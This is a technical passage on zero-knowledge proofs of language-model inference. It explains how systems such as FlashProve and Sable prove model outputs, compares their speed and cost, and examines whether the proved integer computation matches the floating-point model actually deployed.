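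Small steps such as activation functions take up a large share of the proving work because they rely on lookups, which the prover has to process one by one. Multiplying 16,384 tokens by the weights of Qwen2.5-32B takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, or roughly 700 for every lookup. But sumcheck handles the multiplications in bulk, so the prover only has to go through each weight matrix a few times, however long the text is. An activation function that takes a chip almost no time to compute can therefore take longer to prove than a much larger matrix product. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also name the large number of non-linear operations as one of the main difficulties in proving language models in *OpenLLM*.

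### Softmax and attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from a token and the tokens before it. The model computes a score for each of these tokens. Softmax turns the scores into proportions, and attention outputs an average of the tokens' values, weighted by these proportions. To compute the proportions, softmax takes the exponential of every score and divides each exponential by their sum.

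Sable does this in whole numbers. Suppose there are three scores, 3, 1 and 0. The prover subtracts each from the largest, which gives 0, 2 and 3, and looks up 1,024 × e⁻ˣ for each. The table gives 1,024, 139 and 51, which add up to 1,214. Dividing by this total, with the help of another table, gives proportions of about 84%, 11% and 4%, the same as the exact ones after rounding. (The real system also rescales the scores first.)

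A dishonest prover might try to use the wrong maximum. If the maximum is too low, one of the differences will be negative, and the table has no row for it. The prover also has to show which position the maximum came from, so that it can't be too high. Proofs for mixture-of-experts models need similar comparisons. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer sends a token to 8 of 128 experts, and the proof has to show that these 8 had the highest scores.

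The exponential table needs a row for every possible input, so it can become very large. Solberg's has about 8.4 million rows. Liang and colleagues split the input into digits, look up each digit in a small table, and multiply the results. This works because e raised to a sum is the product of the separate exponentials. For a 16-bit input, two tables of 256 rows can replace one table of 65,536 rows. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which covers fine-tuning, uses the same method and finds that it reduces proving work most when the range of inputs is large.

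Attention makes long texts slow to prove. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes 10 scores for a text of 4 tokens and about 134 million for a text of 16,384. Qwen2.5-32B has 40 heads in each of its 64 layers, so for the longer text the prover needs about 3.4 × 10¹¹ softmax lookups and as many committed values. Those are more than half of all the values it commits to. A text of 4,096 tokens has about one sixteenth as many scores. Solberg's prover needed 253 seconds for four separate texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for one text of 16,384, although the total number of tokens is the same.

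### Opening the commitments

The sumchecks and lookups leave a list of claims, such as the claim that W blends to 16 at the numbers 4 and 3. Without a further check, the prover could make up results like 16.

The prover can compute the blend by folding. Written as a list, W is 5, 6, 7, 8. Folding neighbours at 3 gives 8 and 10, and folding those at 4 gives 16. To prove the result, the prover applies the same folds to the encoded copy of the weights from which it built the hash tree. Folding an encoded list gives the encoding of the folded list, at half the length. The prover commits to each folded copy until the list is short enough to send in full.

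The verifier then picks random positions, asks the prover to open the original and the folded copies there, and repeats the folds at those positions. Because the code spreads any error across a large share of the positions, Sable needs to check only 153 positions. To avoid making a separate proof for every claim, Solberg's prover uses random numbers to merge the claims about all the weights and intermediate results, then makes a single opening proof.

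### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

In the protocol described so far, the verifier sends its random numbers one at a time, each after the prover has committed to something. A Sable proof uses about a million random numbers, so sending them this way between two governments would be impractical.

The Fiat–Shamir heuristic avoids the exchange by taking the numbers from a hash. In the sumcheck for the 22, the prover would hash its commitments, the claim of 22 and the coefficients 6, 8 and 2. It would convert the result into a field element, which might be 3, and continue the proof with that number. The verifier later repeats every hash and checks that the prover used the resulting numbers.

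The prover must fix its polynomial before it learns the random point. If it knew in advance that the point would be 3, it could falsely claim 23 and send the polynomial 9 + x + 4x². The values at 0 and 1 add up to 9 + 14 = 23, as required, and the value at 3 is 48, the same as for the true polynomial. When the point comes from a hash of the coefficients, sending these coefficients would almost certainly produce a different point. The hash must also cover the statement being proved. If it left out the commitment to the weights, a prover could work out the random numbers first and then look for weights that fit them. Sable starts by hashing the weight commitment, the question, the answer and a digest of all the tables and constants.

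According to Solberg, a prover that tries many messages in search of a lucky hash multiplies the soundness error by at most the number of hashes it computes. His system also makes the prover solve a puzzle that takes about a billion (2³⁰) hashes before it learns which 153 positions it has to open. An honest prover solves the puzzle once, but a dishonest one has to solve it again each time it tries to get favourable positions.

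### General compilers and protocols for transformers

There are two main ways to build such a system. One is to write a compiler that turns any model into a list of equations and gives the list to a general-purpose proof system. ezkl, which South and colleagues used for their test scores, and ZKML both do this with a proof system called Halo2. The other is to design a protocol around the operations in a transformer, as in zkLLM and zkGPT.

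A compiler works with many kinds of model, and its users need little knowledge of cryptography. But a model's structure can easily get lost in the list of equations. Written out naively, a product of two 5,000 × 5,000 matrices needs 125 billion multiplications, each with its own equation, whereas sumcheck can use the fact that they all belong to one product. Peng and colleagues therefore think sumcheck and GKR often suit neural networks better, since these have regular layers, while general SNARKs are more suitable for computations already written as lists of equations.

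*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that handles long lists by cutting each softmax row into segments of fixed length and proving each segment separately. It fills any empty places in a segment with a large negative number, so that their share comes out as zero. It then merges the segment proofs by recursion, which means proving that earlier proofs were checked correctly. This produces one proof per head, then one per row, and finally one for the whole softmax.

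zkLLM, a protocol for transformers, uses sumcheck for the matrix products, its own lookup argument for the non-linear steps, and a special protocol for attention. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work of proving the non-linear steps by fusing their equations, and rearranges the computation so that the prover can do more of it in parallel. In the paper's own tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, zkGPT was about 185 times as fast as ZKML.

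Gailly and colleagues object that these systems do not cover a complete answer. They describe zkGPT as a partial implementation that proves a single token, and say zkLLM focuses on particular components such as softmax. Their own system, DeepProve, covers every token of the answer for GPT-2 and for Gemma 3, a newer model from Google.

Specialised protocols need new work whenever the design of the models changes. Moving from GPT-2 to Gemma 3 meant proving different forms of attention, normalisation and position encoding. Solberg had to add equations to get from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. A frontier developer that changes its architecture with each generation would have to do such work for each one.

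New equations can also introduce new mistakes. During Sable's development, Solberg found that a dishonest prover could exploit one of the rounding steps. When the step multiplied a number instead of dividing it, the result could wrap around the prime to a wrong value that the verifier would have accepted. A random search produced working forgeries. He fixed the flaw by adding one more lookup, and the software now includes a test that tries to pass such forged values.

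OpenLLM is designed to combine the strengths of both approaches. Yang and colleagues break the model's computation into basic operations, each with its own efficient proof, which a developer can put together for different architectures. They report that it outperforms earlier systems that prove a whole model.

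## How large a model can be proved today, and at what cost?

The largest language model in a published proof of inference is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, the system that produced the proof. The dense models proved so far, in which every token uses every weight, are smaller. Solberg's Sable proves answers from Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion weights. In 2024, the largest language model with a published proof had 13 billion.

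Proving overhead has also fallen quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than plain inference. By November, FlashProve and Sable took about 40 to 100 times as long as plain computation, according to their developers' own measurements.

| System | Model (weights) | Tokens per proof | Hardware | Proving speed | Proof size | Checking time | Zero-knowledge | Public code |
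|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 (124 million) | – | – | about 67 minutes | – | – | Yes | – |
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2 (13 billion) | 2,048 | One A100 GPU | 803 s | 183 kB (7-billion version) | 2.4 s (7-billion version) | Yes | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 (124 million) | – | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | – | – | Yes | – |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, Gemma 3 | Whole answer | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
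| VerInf (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion, 16 billion active) | 1,000 | – | 14.3 hours | – | – | – | – |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | about 16,000 | One H100 GPU | 53 tokens per second (company's own figure) | – | – | Claimed | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion, 16 billion active) | 1,024 | One H100 GPU | 110 tokens per second | 19 MB | 17 s | Yes | Yes |
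| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B (32.5 billion) | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No | Yes |
| Sable, longer text | Qwen2.5-32B (32.5 billion) | 16,384 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s | No | Yes |

The times for zkLLM and zkGPT come from Solberg's comparison of several of these systems. The proof size and checking time for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which gives 388 seconds for proving one inference with the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2. The ZKML time is an estimate, calculated by multiplying zkGPT's 21.8 seconds by the 185-fold speedup over ZKML that zkGPT's developers reported.

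DeepProve's code has been public since June 2026. In a social media post, *DeepProve is open source*, nikkolasg (2026) invites users to run their own benchmarks for GPT-2 and Gemma 3, and for LLaMA-2 without optimisation. The VerInf time comes from Anthropic's technical report, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

### FlashProve

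To use FlashProve, State A would first commit to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes for Llama 4 Maverick. It could then make proofs for about 16 million requests before needing a new commitment, because each commitment keeps the weights hidden for only a limited number of proofs. State B would download the 6.5 MB commitment once and 18.78 MB for every proof. These figures appear in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

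The prover needs only one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Llama 4 Maverick's weights take up about 200 GB at 4 bits each, so they stay in the host computer's memory, and the prover passes them to the GPU in pieces about the size of a layer. The host needs about 290 GB of memory in all.

It handles 24 requests at a time, each a window of 1,024 tokens. A batch takes 223 seconds, which works out to 110 tokens per second. Most of these are tokens the model reads, though. By default, each proof checks only the token the model would write next after the window, so the rate is about one checked token every nine seconds.

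An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the researchers measured no difference in speed. This makes sense because the next token depends on the whole window, so the prover has to prove the computation for every position anyway. But the optional setting accepts some tokens that did not have the highest score, so it gives B a weaker guarantee about each token.

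FlashProve takes about six times as long to prove a request alone as it does per request in a full batch. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a different way of checking inference and is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt. In a full batch of 24, each request takes 9.3 seconds of GPU time. A customer who wanted a proof immediately would therefore pay far more than one who could wait for 23 other requests.

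Checking the proof takes less computation than producing it. It takes about 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24, so B gains little from a bigger computer. B doesn't need a GPU.

Anthropic measured the overhead by comparing the prover with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, reading prompts with the same model on eight H100s. Per GPU, the proofs took about 72 times as long on average and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. The ratio is higher at heavy load because vLLM is more efficient when it processes many requests together. The figures imply that vLLM read roughly 8,000 tokens per second per GPU on average and 10,000 at the heaviest load.

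The prototype's window of 1,024 tokens holds about two pages of text, and Infobae points out that real conversations are much longer. FlashProve works only for mixture-of-experts models, and it proves an integer version of the model that picks each token deterministically. Ticong adds that the code repository describes the software as an unmaintained research artefact, and that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services. Still, Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", which is close to what States A and B would want from them.

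### Sable

Sable proves dense models and longer texts. It proves a 4,096-token pass through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 GB of memory. Proving four such texts together cuts the time to 63 seconds per text, because they share the work on the weights. At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a single text and 4.4 cents per text in a group of four.

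These times exclude the one-time commitment to the weights and the roughly 24 minutes the prover takes to compile its GPU programs on each new type of machine.

The proof covers the whole reply. In the tests, each text was a prompt of random tokens followed by 16 tokens that the model generated. Proving time depends almost entirely on the total length, so a proof for a reply of 1,000 tokens after a prompt of 3,000 should take about as long as one for 16 tokens after a prompt of 4,080. The content of the text makes no difference either. Solberg also timed the prover on a passage from Wikipedia, and it took 92.3 seconds.

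Sable's proofs are large. A proof for a text of 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, and the largest in Solberg's tests, for Qwen3-32B and 16,384 tokens, is 477 MiB. An auditor could download a file of that size occasionally, but a service couldn't attach one to every reply. Checking a proof takes 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core, and Solberg estimates that a faster version of the checking program would take only a few seconds.

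Hiding the weights would add to this overhead. Solberg says the steps needed to make the proofs zero-knowledge are standard, but he hasn't implemented them.

### A company's claim

Attestable announced $20 million in seed funding on 11 August 2026. It said that practical zero-knowledge proofs of inference had been thought impossible and that it had solved the problem. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company's technical post labels its benchmarks "alpha results" and describes its 16,000-token window and its conversion of matrix multiplications to integers as temporary limits. An earlier version of the article, *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, gives the speed as 53 tokens per second for one 16,000-token sequence on Gemma 4 31B and notes that outsiders had nothing to re-run as of 12 August. In November, Anthropic's report gave the speed as 53 to 77 tokens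 per second and noted that Attestable had still not published its code.

The claim is plausible. Sable proves a text of similar length, for a model of almost the same size, at about 41 tokens per second. Attestable would therefore be about 30% faster on a comparable GPU, a gain that better engineering could easily achieve. But Attestable also says its proofs are zero-knowledge, and Sable's are not, so the company would be doing more work in less time. Nobody outside the company can confirm the claim until it releases the prover, or at least a set of proofs with a program to check them.

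The claim about smaller models in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, needs similar caution. The preprint describes zero-knowledge proofs for models that run on ordinary floating-point software without any changes. Its main result is a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 0.6 billion weights, in 450 seconds of GPU time. That is about five times as long as Sable takes for a model fifty times the size. Still, a method that avoids the integer version altogether would be very useful to State A if others can reproduce it.

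### Comparing the systems

The systems in the table differ in too many ways for it to serve as a ranking. Overhead is the least reliable figure because it depends on what the proof time is compared with. Sable's proof takes 92.5 seconds. Solberg's own engine for the integer version reads the 4,096 tokens and writes 16 more in 1.86 seconds, which gives an overhead of 50. SGLang, another widely used program for running language models, does the same work with 8-bit floating-point numbers in about 1.06 seconds, which raises the overhead to about 90. If the comparison covers only reading the prompt, as FlashProve's does, SGLang needs 0.46 seconds and the overhead is about 200.

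By that last measure, Sable's overhead is nearly three times FlashProve's, which is 72, although the two provers take similar time per active weight. Most of the gap comes from the plain runs, where the mixture-of-experts model was slower for its number of active weights than the dense one.

A slow plain program can also make a prover's overhead look low. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Sable's overhead is only 17, but Solberg explains that his engine is slow at generating single tokens with this model. Each token takes 201 milliseconds, five times as long as with the larger Qwen3-32B. Measured against the time to read the prompt alone, the overhead is 41.

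Solberg gets closer to a fair comparison by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights that each token uses. The result is in trillionths of a second:

| System and model | Time per active weight and token |
|---|---|
| VerInf, Llama 4 Maverick | about 3,200 |
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2 13B | 30.2 |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | about 0.6 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 |
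| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.4 to 6.3 |

The VerInf and Attestable values come from applying his formula to their published times. VerInf proved the same model as FlashProve but took 5,700 times as long per token. Part of the difference may come from the hardware, which Infobae's summary doesn't describe.

This measure still leaves out differences in what the proofs guarantee. As Solberg points out, if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as a complete shorter reply, whereas Sable checks the stopping rule. But FlashProve hides the weights, and its times include the extra work of hiding them. As Gailly and colleagues noted, zkGPT's time covers only a single token, and its model is small, so fixed overhead has a larger effect.

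The hardware differs as well. In the zkGPT paper's tests on GPT-2 small, zkLLM took 15.8 seconds and zkGPT took 21.8, but zkGPT ran on an ordinary processor. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many computing cores as the A100 that zkLLM used, so some of the 40- to 64-fold difference between Sable and zkLLM comes from the newer chip.

A proof can also cover a larger dense model if the verifier accepts a weaker guarantee. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a prover that commits to the computation of every layer and then proves only a random selection of layers. Its tests range from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2, which is more than twice the size of Sable's largest model. The test on the 70-billion-weight model was a single run, and the software is a modified copy of DeepProve.

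### What a budget of 5% would buy

Suppose State A agrees to spend an extra 5% of its inference computing on proofs. With an overhead of 72, proving every answer would take 72 times the computing that the answers themselves needed, or 7,200%. The share of answers that A can prove is therefore

$$\frac{0.05}{72} = \frac{1}{1{,}440}.$$

At FlashProve's heavy-load overhead of 94, it is one in 1,880, and at Sable's 41 to 50 it is one in 820 to 1,000.

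Suppose A's service reads ten million requests a day, each with 1,024 tokens. At FlashProve's speeds, the plain computation would keep about 15 GPUs busy, and proving every request would take about 1,075 more. Proving one request in 1,440 would take three-quarters of one GPU and produce about 6,900 proofs a day. Each day, B would download 130 GB of proofs and use about 40 hours of processor time to check them, which two processor cores can handle.

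B should choose which answers A has to prove, and only after A has committed to all of them. Otherwise A could prove only the honest ones. If A used a different model for one answer in every thousand, 6,900 random checks a day would miss all the false answers on only about one day in a thousand. If A cheated on one answer in 100,000, B's chance of catching it on a given day would be about 7%, rising to nearly 90% over a month.

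Random checks are much less likely to catch a single important lie. If A swaps the model for only one answer, B has a one in 1,440 chance of picking that answer. B could also ask for proofs of sensitive answers, but it would have to know which ones are sensitive.

The calculation assumes that reading prompts takes most of the GPU time. Writing answers takes more GPU time per token, so a service that writes a lot uses more GPU time in total, and 5% of that time is enough for more proofs. In Solberg's figures for running Qwen2.5-32B in SGLang with 32 requests at a time, a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a reply of 512 take about 1.4 seconds of GPU time per request. The proof for a text that long would take about 70 seconds if the prover handled four together, so the overhead would be about 50 times, compared with about 140 times for reading alone. The estimate of one in 1,440 is therefore cautious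 for a service that writes long replies.

### Where the speed came from

Proofs of inference are roughly 50 times faster per active weight than in 2024, and much of the gain comes from using smaller numbers. zkLLM and zkGPT use fields whose elements are about 256 bits long. A GPU has to split each element into eight 32-bit pieces, so multiplying two elements by the ordinary method takes 64 multiplications before the remainder step. FlashProve uses 64-bit numbers. Sable's numbers fit into 31 bits, so multiplying two of them takes only one multiplication before that step.

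The saving is smaller than 64-fold in practice. The verifier's random numbers still come from a much larger field, so the prover works with larger numbers after the first rounds of each sumcheck. The prover also has to rule out wrap-around.

Both systems also commit to data with hash trees, whereas zkLLM uses elliptic curves. A GPU can encode and hash data very quickly. Sable, for example, encodes 26 columns of about eight million numbers each in 6.2 milliseconds. But the resulting proofs are much longer. zkLLM's 183 kB proof is about a hundredth the size of FlashProve's and takes only 2.4 seconds to check.

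Recursion could shrink the long proofs, since B would receive only the last one. Solberg estimates that the first round would add about 10% to Sable's proving time, now that he has cut the hash operations in the check from 17.8 million to 4.2 million. He has built the part that proves the hashing, but the rest is still missing.

Writing the prover for GPUs helped further. A single layer takes several thousand Fiat–Shamir rounds, and the GPU has to wait in each one if the host computer does the hashing. Sable does the hashing on the GPU. It also records the sequence of GPU operations for one layer and replays it for the others. According to Solberg, the replay alone cut the time for 4,096 tokens from 133 to 106 seconds.

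Sparse models contribute a great deal to the headline numbers because the prover skips the idle experts. But some of the proving work doesn't shrink with the number of active weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many weights per token as the dense Qwen3-32B, but Sable still needs 85 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens with it, compared with 122 seconds for the dense model. Attention takes the same form in both, and the opening proof has to cover all 30.5 billion weights of the sparse model. The benefit is larger when the prover handles several texts at once. With four texts, the sparse model takes 182 seconds and the dense model takes 486.

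According to Enter.co's *FlashProve*, Anthropic claims that its AI model, Claude, produced the improvements by finding new ways to apply tools from the cryptographic literature. Ticong describes a smaller role, in which Claude helped to optimise the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, and the techniques above were all in use elsewhere. If the claim is true, though, it matters for the two states, because AI models could keep the cost of proofs falling quickly but might also become better at finding flaws in proof systems.

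### Costs that grow with the length of the text

Most of the work in a proof grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but the work for attention grows with the square of that number.

Solberg's timings for 16,384 tokens are 253 seconds when the tokens are split into four texts and 398 seconds when they form one. The single text requires four times as many comparisons between tokens, so the extra 145 seconds must be the time for three-quarters of its comparisons. Attention therefore takes about 193 of the 398 seconds, and everything else takes about 205.

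If the same pattern continued, a proof for a text of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, would take about 3.9 hours on one GPU, and attention would account for almost 90% of that time. At $2.50 an hour, the proof would cost just under $10. A proof for a million tokens would take more than nine days and cost about $560. Using many GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost.

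Memory currently limits how long a text Sable can handle. Its proof for 16,384 tokens uses 72 of the GPU's 96 GiB, and a test with 32,768 tokens ran out of memory at the start. FlashProve avoids the problem by proving at most 1,024 tokens, a length at which attention is a small part of the work.

Overhead doesn't reflect this growth, because plain attention also becomes slower with length. Sable's overhead falls from 50 for one text of 4,096 tokens to 41 for one of 16,384. A state that set its budget as a percentage of its inference computing would still need far more GPU time for each long text it proved.

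Many models already restrict attention in most of their layers to a limited number of recent tokens, and Solberg expects this to remove most of the comparisons for those models. Making the integer version more accurate would lengthen the proof. He estimates that giving the attention scores finer precision would add 30% to its length for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384.

The verifier's work grows much more slowly than the prover's. When the text becomes four times as long, Sable's prover commits to about five times as many values, but the proof is only 2.6 times as large and takes 2.1 times as long to check.

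## Is the proved computation the one that actually ran?

The proved computation often differs from the one that ran. AI services normally use floating-point arithmetic, while most proof systems for language models prove an integer version. The two versions give similar but not always identical answers, so State A could provide a valid proof about a model that has never served users. State A can address this by deploying the integer version, proving that its floating-point results lie within rounding error, or making the GPU's results repeatable to the last bit.

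### Why the same model gives different results

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Many language models use bf16, a 16-bit format with eight binary digits of precision. In bf16, 256 + 1 + 1 comes to 256 if the ones are added one at a time and 258 if they are added together first. GPUs usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, where the same thing happens at about 16.8 million.

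According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the order of additions depends on both hardware and software. The chip's circuits fix it at the lowest level. On Nvidia's A100, for example, one circuit adds eight products to a running total at once. Software chooses the order for combining these blocks according to the size of the matrices, which depends on how many requests the GPU handles together. Chips also approximate functions such as exponentials, and the approximations differ between chip generations.

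Cankaya ran two widely used inference programs unmodified. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. Changing these conditions often changed the results. Upgrading Nvidia's CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 shifted the internal values of Qwen2.5-7B by 1 to 5%. Adding other requests to a batch could change the results for the original request, although the content of the added requests made no difference.

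True randomness appeared only in some models with compressed integer weights, because their software lets several threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Everything else was predictable to someone who knew the exact set-up.

### Deploying the integer version

Whole-number sums come out the same in any order, as long as no value overflows. Sable's integer version divides each list of numbers entering a matrix product by a single power of two, called the scale, and rounds the results to whole numbers between −127 and 127. With a scale of 8, the list 904, −344, 11 becomes 113, −43, 1. The model still rounds, but always at the same points and by the same rule. This loses some precision, since the 11 now counts as 8.

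Solberg measured how much this reduces quality by comparing the integer versions of three models with their 16-bit originals. He ran both versions on the same Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) and counted how often they ranked the same next token highest. He also evaluated them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Same top token as the original | MMLU score, integer and original | GSM8K score, integer and original |
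|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 81.8% and 83.2% | 88.0% and 88.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 80.4% and 81.8% | 92.2% and 93.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 78.0% and 79.6% | 91.4% and 92.7% |

The integer versions lose at most 1.7 percentage points on either test. Ordinary 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B do better, agreeing with the original on 94 to 96% of tokens and losing at most 0.2 points on MMLU.

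FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick stays closer to its original model than Sable's integer versions do to theirs. According to Solberg, the FlashProve version's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, but Anthropic ran no task benchmarks such as MMLU.

A model's behaviour can change even when its test scores stay similar. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers by thinking aloud, while the original began 92 that way. Answers in that style were less often correct. Solberg's tests cover knowledge and arithmetic, so they don't show whether an integer version refuses the same dangerous requests as the original.

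Better conversion could recover some of the loss. Solberg traced about a third of the gap in Qwen2.5-32B to the 8-bit numbers inside attention, where more precision would lengthen the proofs. For the two Qwen3 models, he removed 23% and 53% of the gap by dividing the existing precision differently, without adding proving time.

A would also need about 70% more GPUs for the same service, judging by Solberg's test of Qwen2.5-32B with 32 requests at a time. The integer version produced 213 tokens per second overall, compared with 366 for an 8-bit floating-point version. Much of the difference came from reading the prompts, which took the integer version 2.7 times as long. The 16-bit original produced 196 tokens per second, partly because its larger weights left too little memory for all 32 requests at once.

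The integer version can also fail if a value leaves its permitted range, and an honest prover then has to refuse. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences meant to cause trouble, but someone who knew the weights could still search for such a case. If the weights are public, a customer can run the model to check that a refusal was genuine. B doesn't have A's weights, so B would have to trust A.

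If A accepts these drawbacks, the mismatch disappears. The integer computation has only one correct result, so the proof applies to the answer users received, whichever chip produced it.

### Accepting results within rounding error

*FlashProve-Next*, the unreviewed single-author preprint from November 2026, takes the opposite approach and leaves the deployed floating-point model unchanged. While the model runs, the software records the inputs and outputs of its operations. Some operations are later selected at random, and the proof recomputes each one from its recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output matches within an allowance for rounding. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, errors do not accumulate from one layer to the next.

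Storing a result in bf16 can change it by up to about 0.4%. The allowance for rounding error has to grow with the size of the terms, because a fixed percentage of the result can be too small. In 1,000 − 999, for example, an error of 0.4% in the first number is about four times the result.

It also has to be wide enough that an honest prover never fails. Otherwise, whether a proof succeeds would depend on the model's hidden values, and B could learn about them by sending many questions and seeing which proofs fail.

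The preprint reports no false alarms in 392,928 checks on two small models or in a second round of about 1.85 million checks on five models. Its tests did reveal a problem with a default setting in PyTorch, the underlying software library, that lets some GPU operations keep partial sums in bf16. With that setting on, three-quarters of the prompt results from two of Qwen3-0.6B's operations fell outside the allowance, by up to 31 times. Keeping these sums and the final token scores in 32 bits reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7%. A state that left the default setting on could appear to be cheating even if it ran exactly the model it had declared.

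A tolerance accepts any deviation small enough to pass for rounding, so A can skip some work that barely affects the result and has some choice between tokens with nearly equal scores. In the preprint's tests on long texts, a prover that knew in advance which work mattered least could have skipped more than half the computation at 32,768 tokens. An additional check reduced this to about a third.

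The preprint's default thresholds are looser still. A proof can pass even if operations that make up almost half of the computing work fall outside the allowance. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 random checks instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The default is meant to catch a company that saves money by swapping in a cheaper model. The preprint explicitly excludes small changes that a provider makes to the output after doing all the computing. State B may worry about those changes most, because a government that alters a few important answers isn't doing it to save money.

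Even a perfect score on these checks would show only that A holds a record of a computation that fits the committed model, as with any proof made after the answer. The preprint argues that making the record later saves no money, since it takes at least as much computing as honest inference. But the record doesn't show which GPU did the work or when.

Bitan and colleagues have proposed a sumcheck for approximate computations, which would build tolerance for small errors into the protocol. Ordinary sumcheck can't distinguish a nearly correct sum from a wrong one, because in modular arithmetic, multiplying an error of any size by the verifier's random point turns it into an arbitrary number.

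Accepting small errors gives a dishonest prover a better chance of passing. In the earlier example, g(x) = 6 + 8x + 2x² and the true sum is 22. Suppose the verifier uses ordinary decimals, picks a random point between 0 and 1, and accepts any discrepancy up to 0.001. An honest prover whose rounding produced 22.001 can send 6 + 8.001x + 2x² and will always pass. But a dishonest prover who claims 23 can send 6.5 + 6x + 4x², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 23. This polynomial matches the true one at 0.5 and stays within 0.001 of it nearby, so the false claim passes about 4.5% of the time. In Sable's field, the chance is below one in 2¹²⁰. An approximate protocol has to reduce the chance of error in some other way, for instance by repeating the check.

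### Making the GPU repeatable

Cankaya's experiments suggest that repeating a computation exactly requires little more than good records. The GPU type, weights, software versions and division of work rarely change while a service is running. The batch size does change, but it can be recorded as one whole number per pass through the model.

A verifier with those records doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. Given a text of 4,000 tokens, it exactly reproduced all 71 million of the GPU's intermediate values for the attention part of a layer in Qwen3-4B. The program includes a 4-gigabyte table that lists the output of the chip's exponential circuit for every possible input.

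The slowdown depends on how the developer achieves repeatability:

- Keeping records of the set-up has a negligible effect on speed, according to Cankaya.
- Software whose results don't depend on the batch size reduced throughput by about 20% in work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, claims minimal overhead for similar software in its V4 models. Cankaya cites both figures.
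- *FlashProve-Next* cites a slowdown of 58 to 98% for the reproducible operations in Verde, a system in which several parties run the same computation and a referee settles disagreements.

Making results independent of the batch size removes one way for State B to detect requests that A failed to declare. If the batch affects the rounding, those extra requests can leave a trace in the output. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require software that is sensitive to whatever the verifier wants to check.

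Repeatability mainly helps a verifier who can rerun the model, which requires the weights. To prove a repeatable GPU run in zero knowledge, A would have to prove every rounding decision the chip made, including the entries it used from that 4-gigabyte table.

### Why training makes the mismatch worse

When A proves an answer, the text is already fixed, so rounding errors build up over only one pass. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference in one step affects every later step. If a difference of one part in ten million grew by 1% per step, it would be as large as the weights after about 1,600 steps. Real differences may grow faster or slower, or shrink. Cankaya's experiments cover only inference, so they don't show how quickly two training runs diverge.

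A tolerance is also riskier in training because small deviations can add up. Suppose each of 100,000 steps may move a weight by one millionth more or less than it should. Random errors mostly cancel, and would typically leave the weight off by about 0.0003. A prover that used the full tolerance in the same direction at every step could leave it off by 0.1 and still pass every check.

Integer arithmetic would remove this freedom. For inference, A can convert the finished model to integers, but for training, converting the final weights would prove nothing about the steps that produced them. A would have to train in integer arithmetic from the start. Solberg's accuracy figures don't show how accurate such a model would be, because they come from models trained in floating point and converted afterwards.

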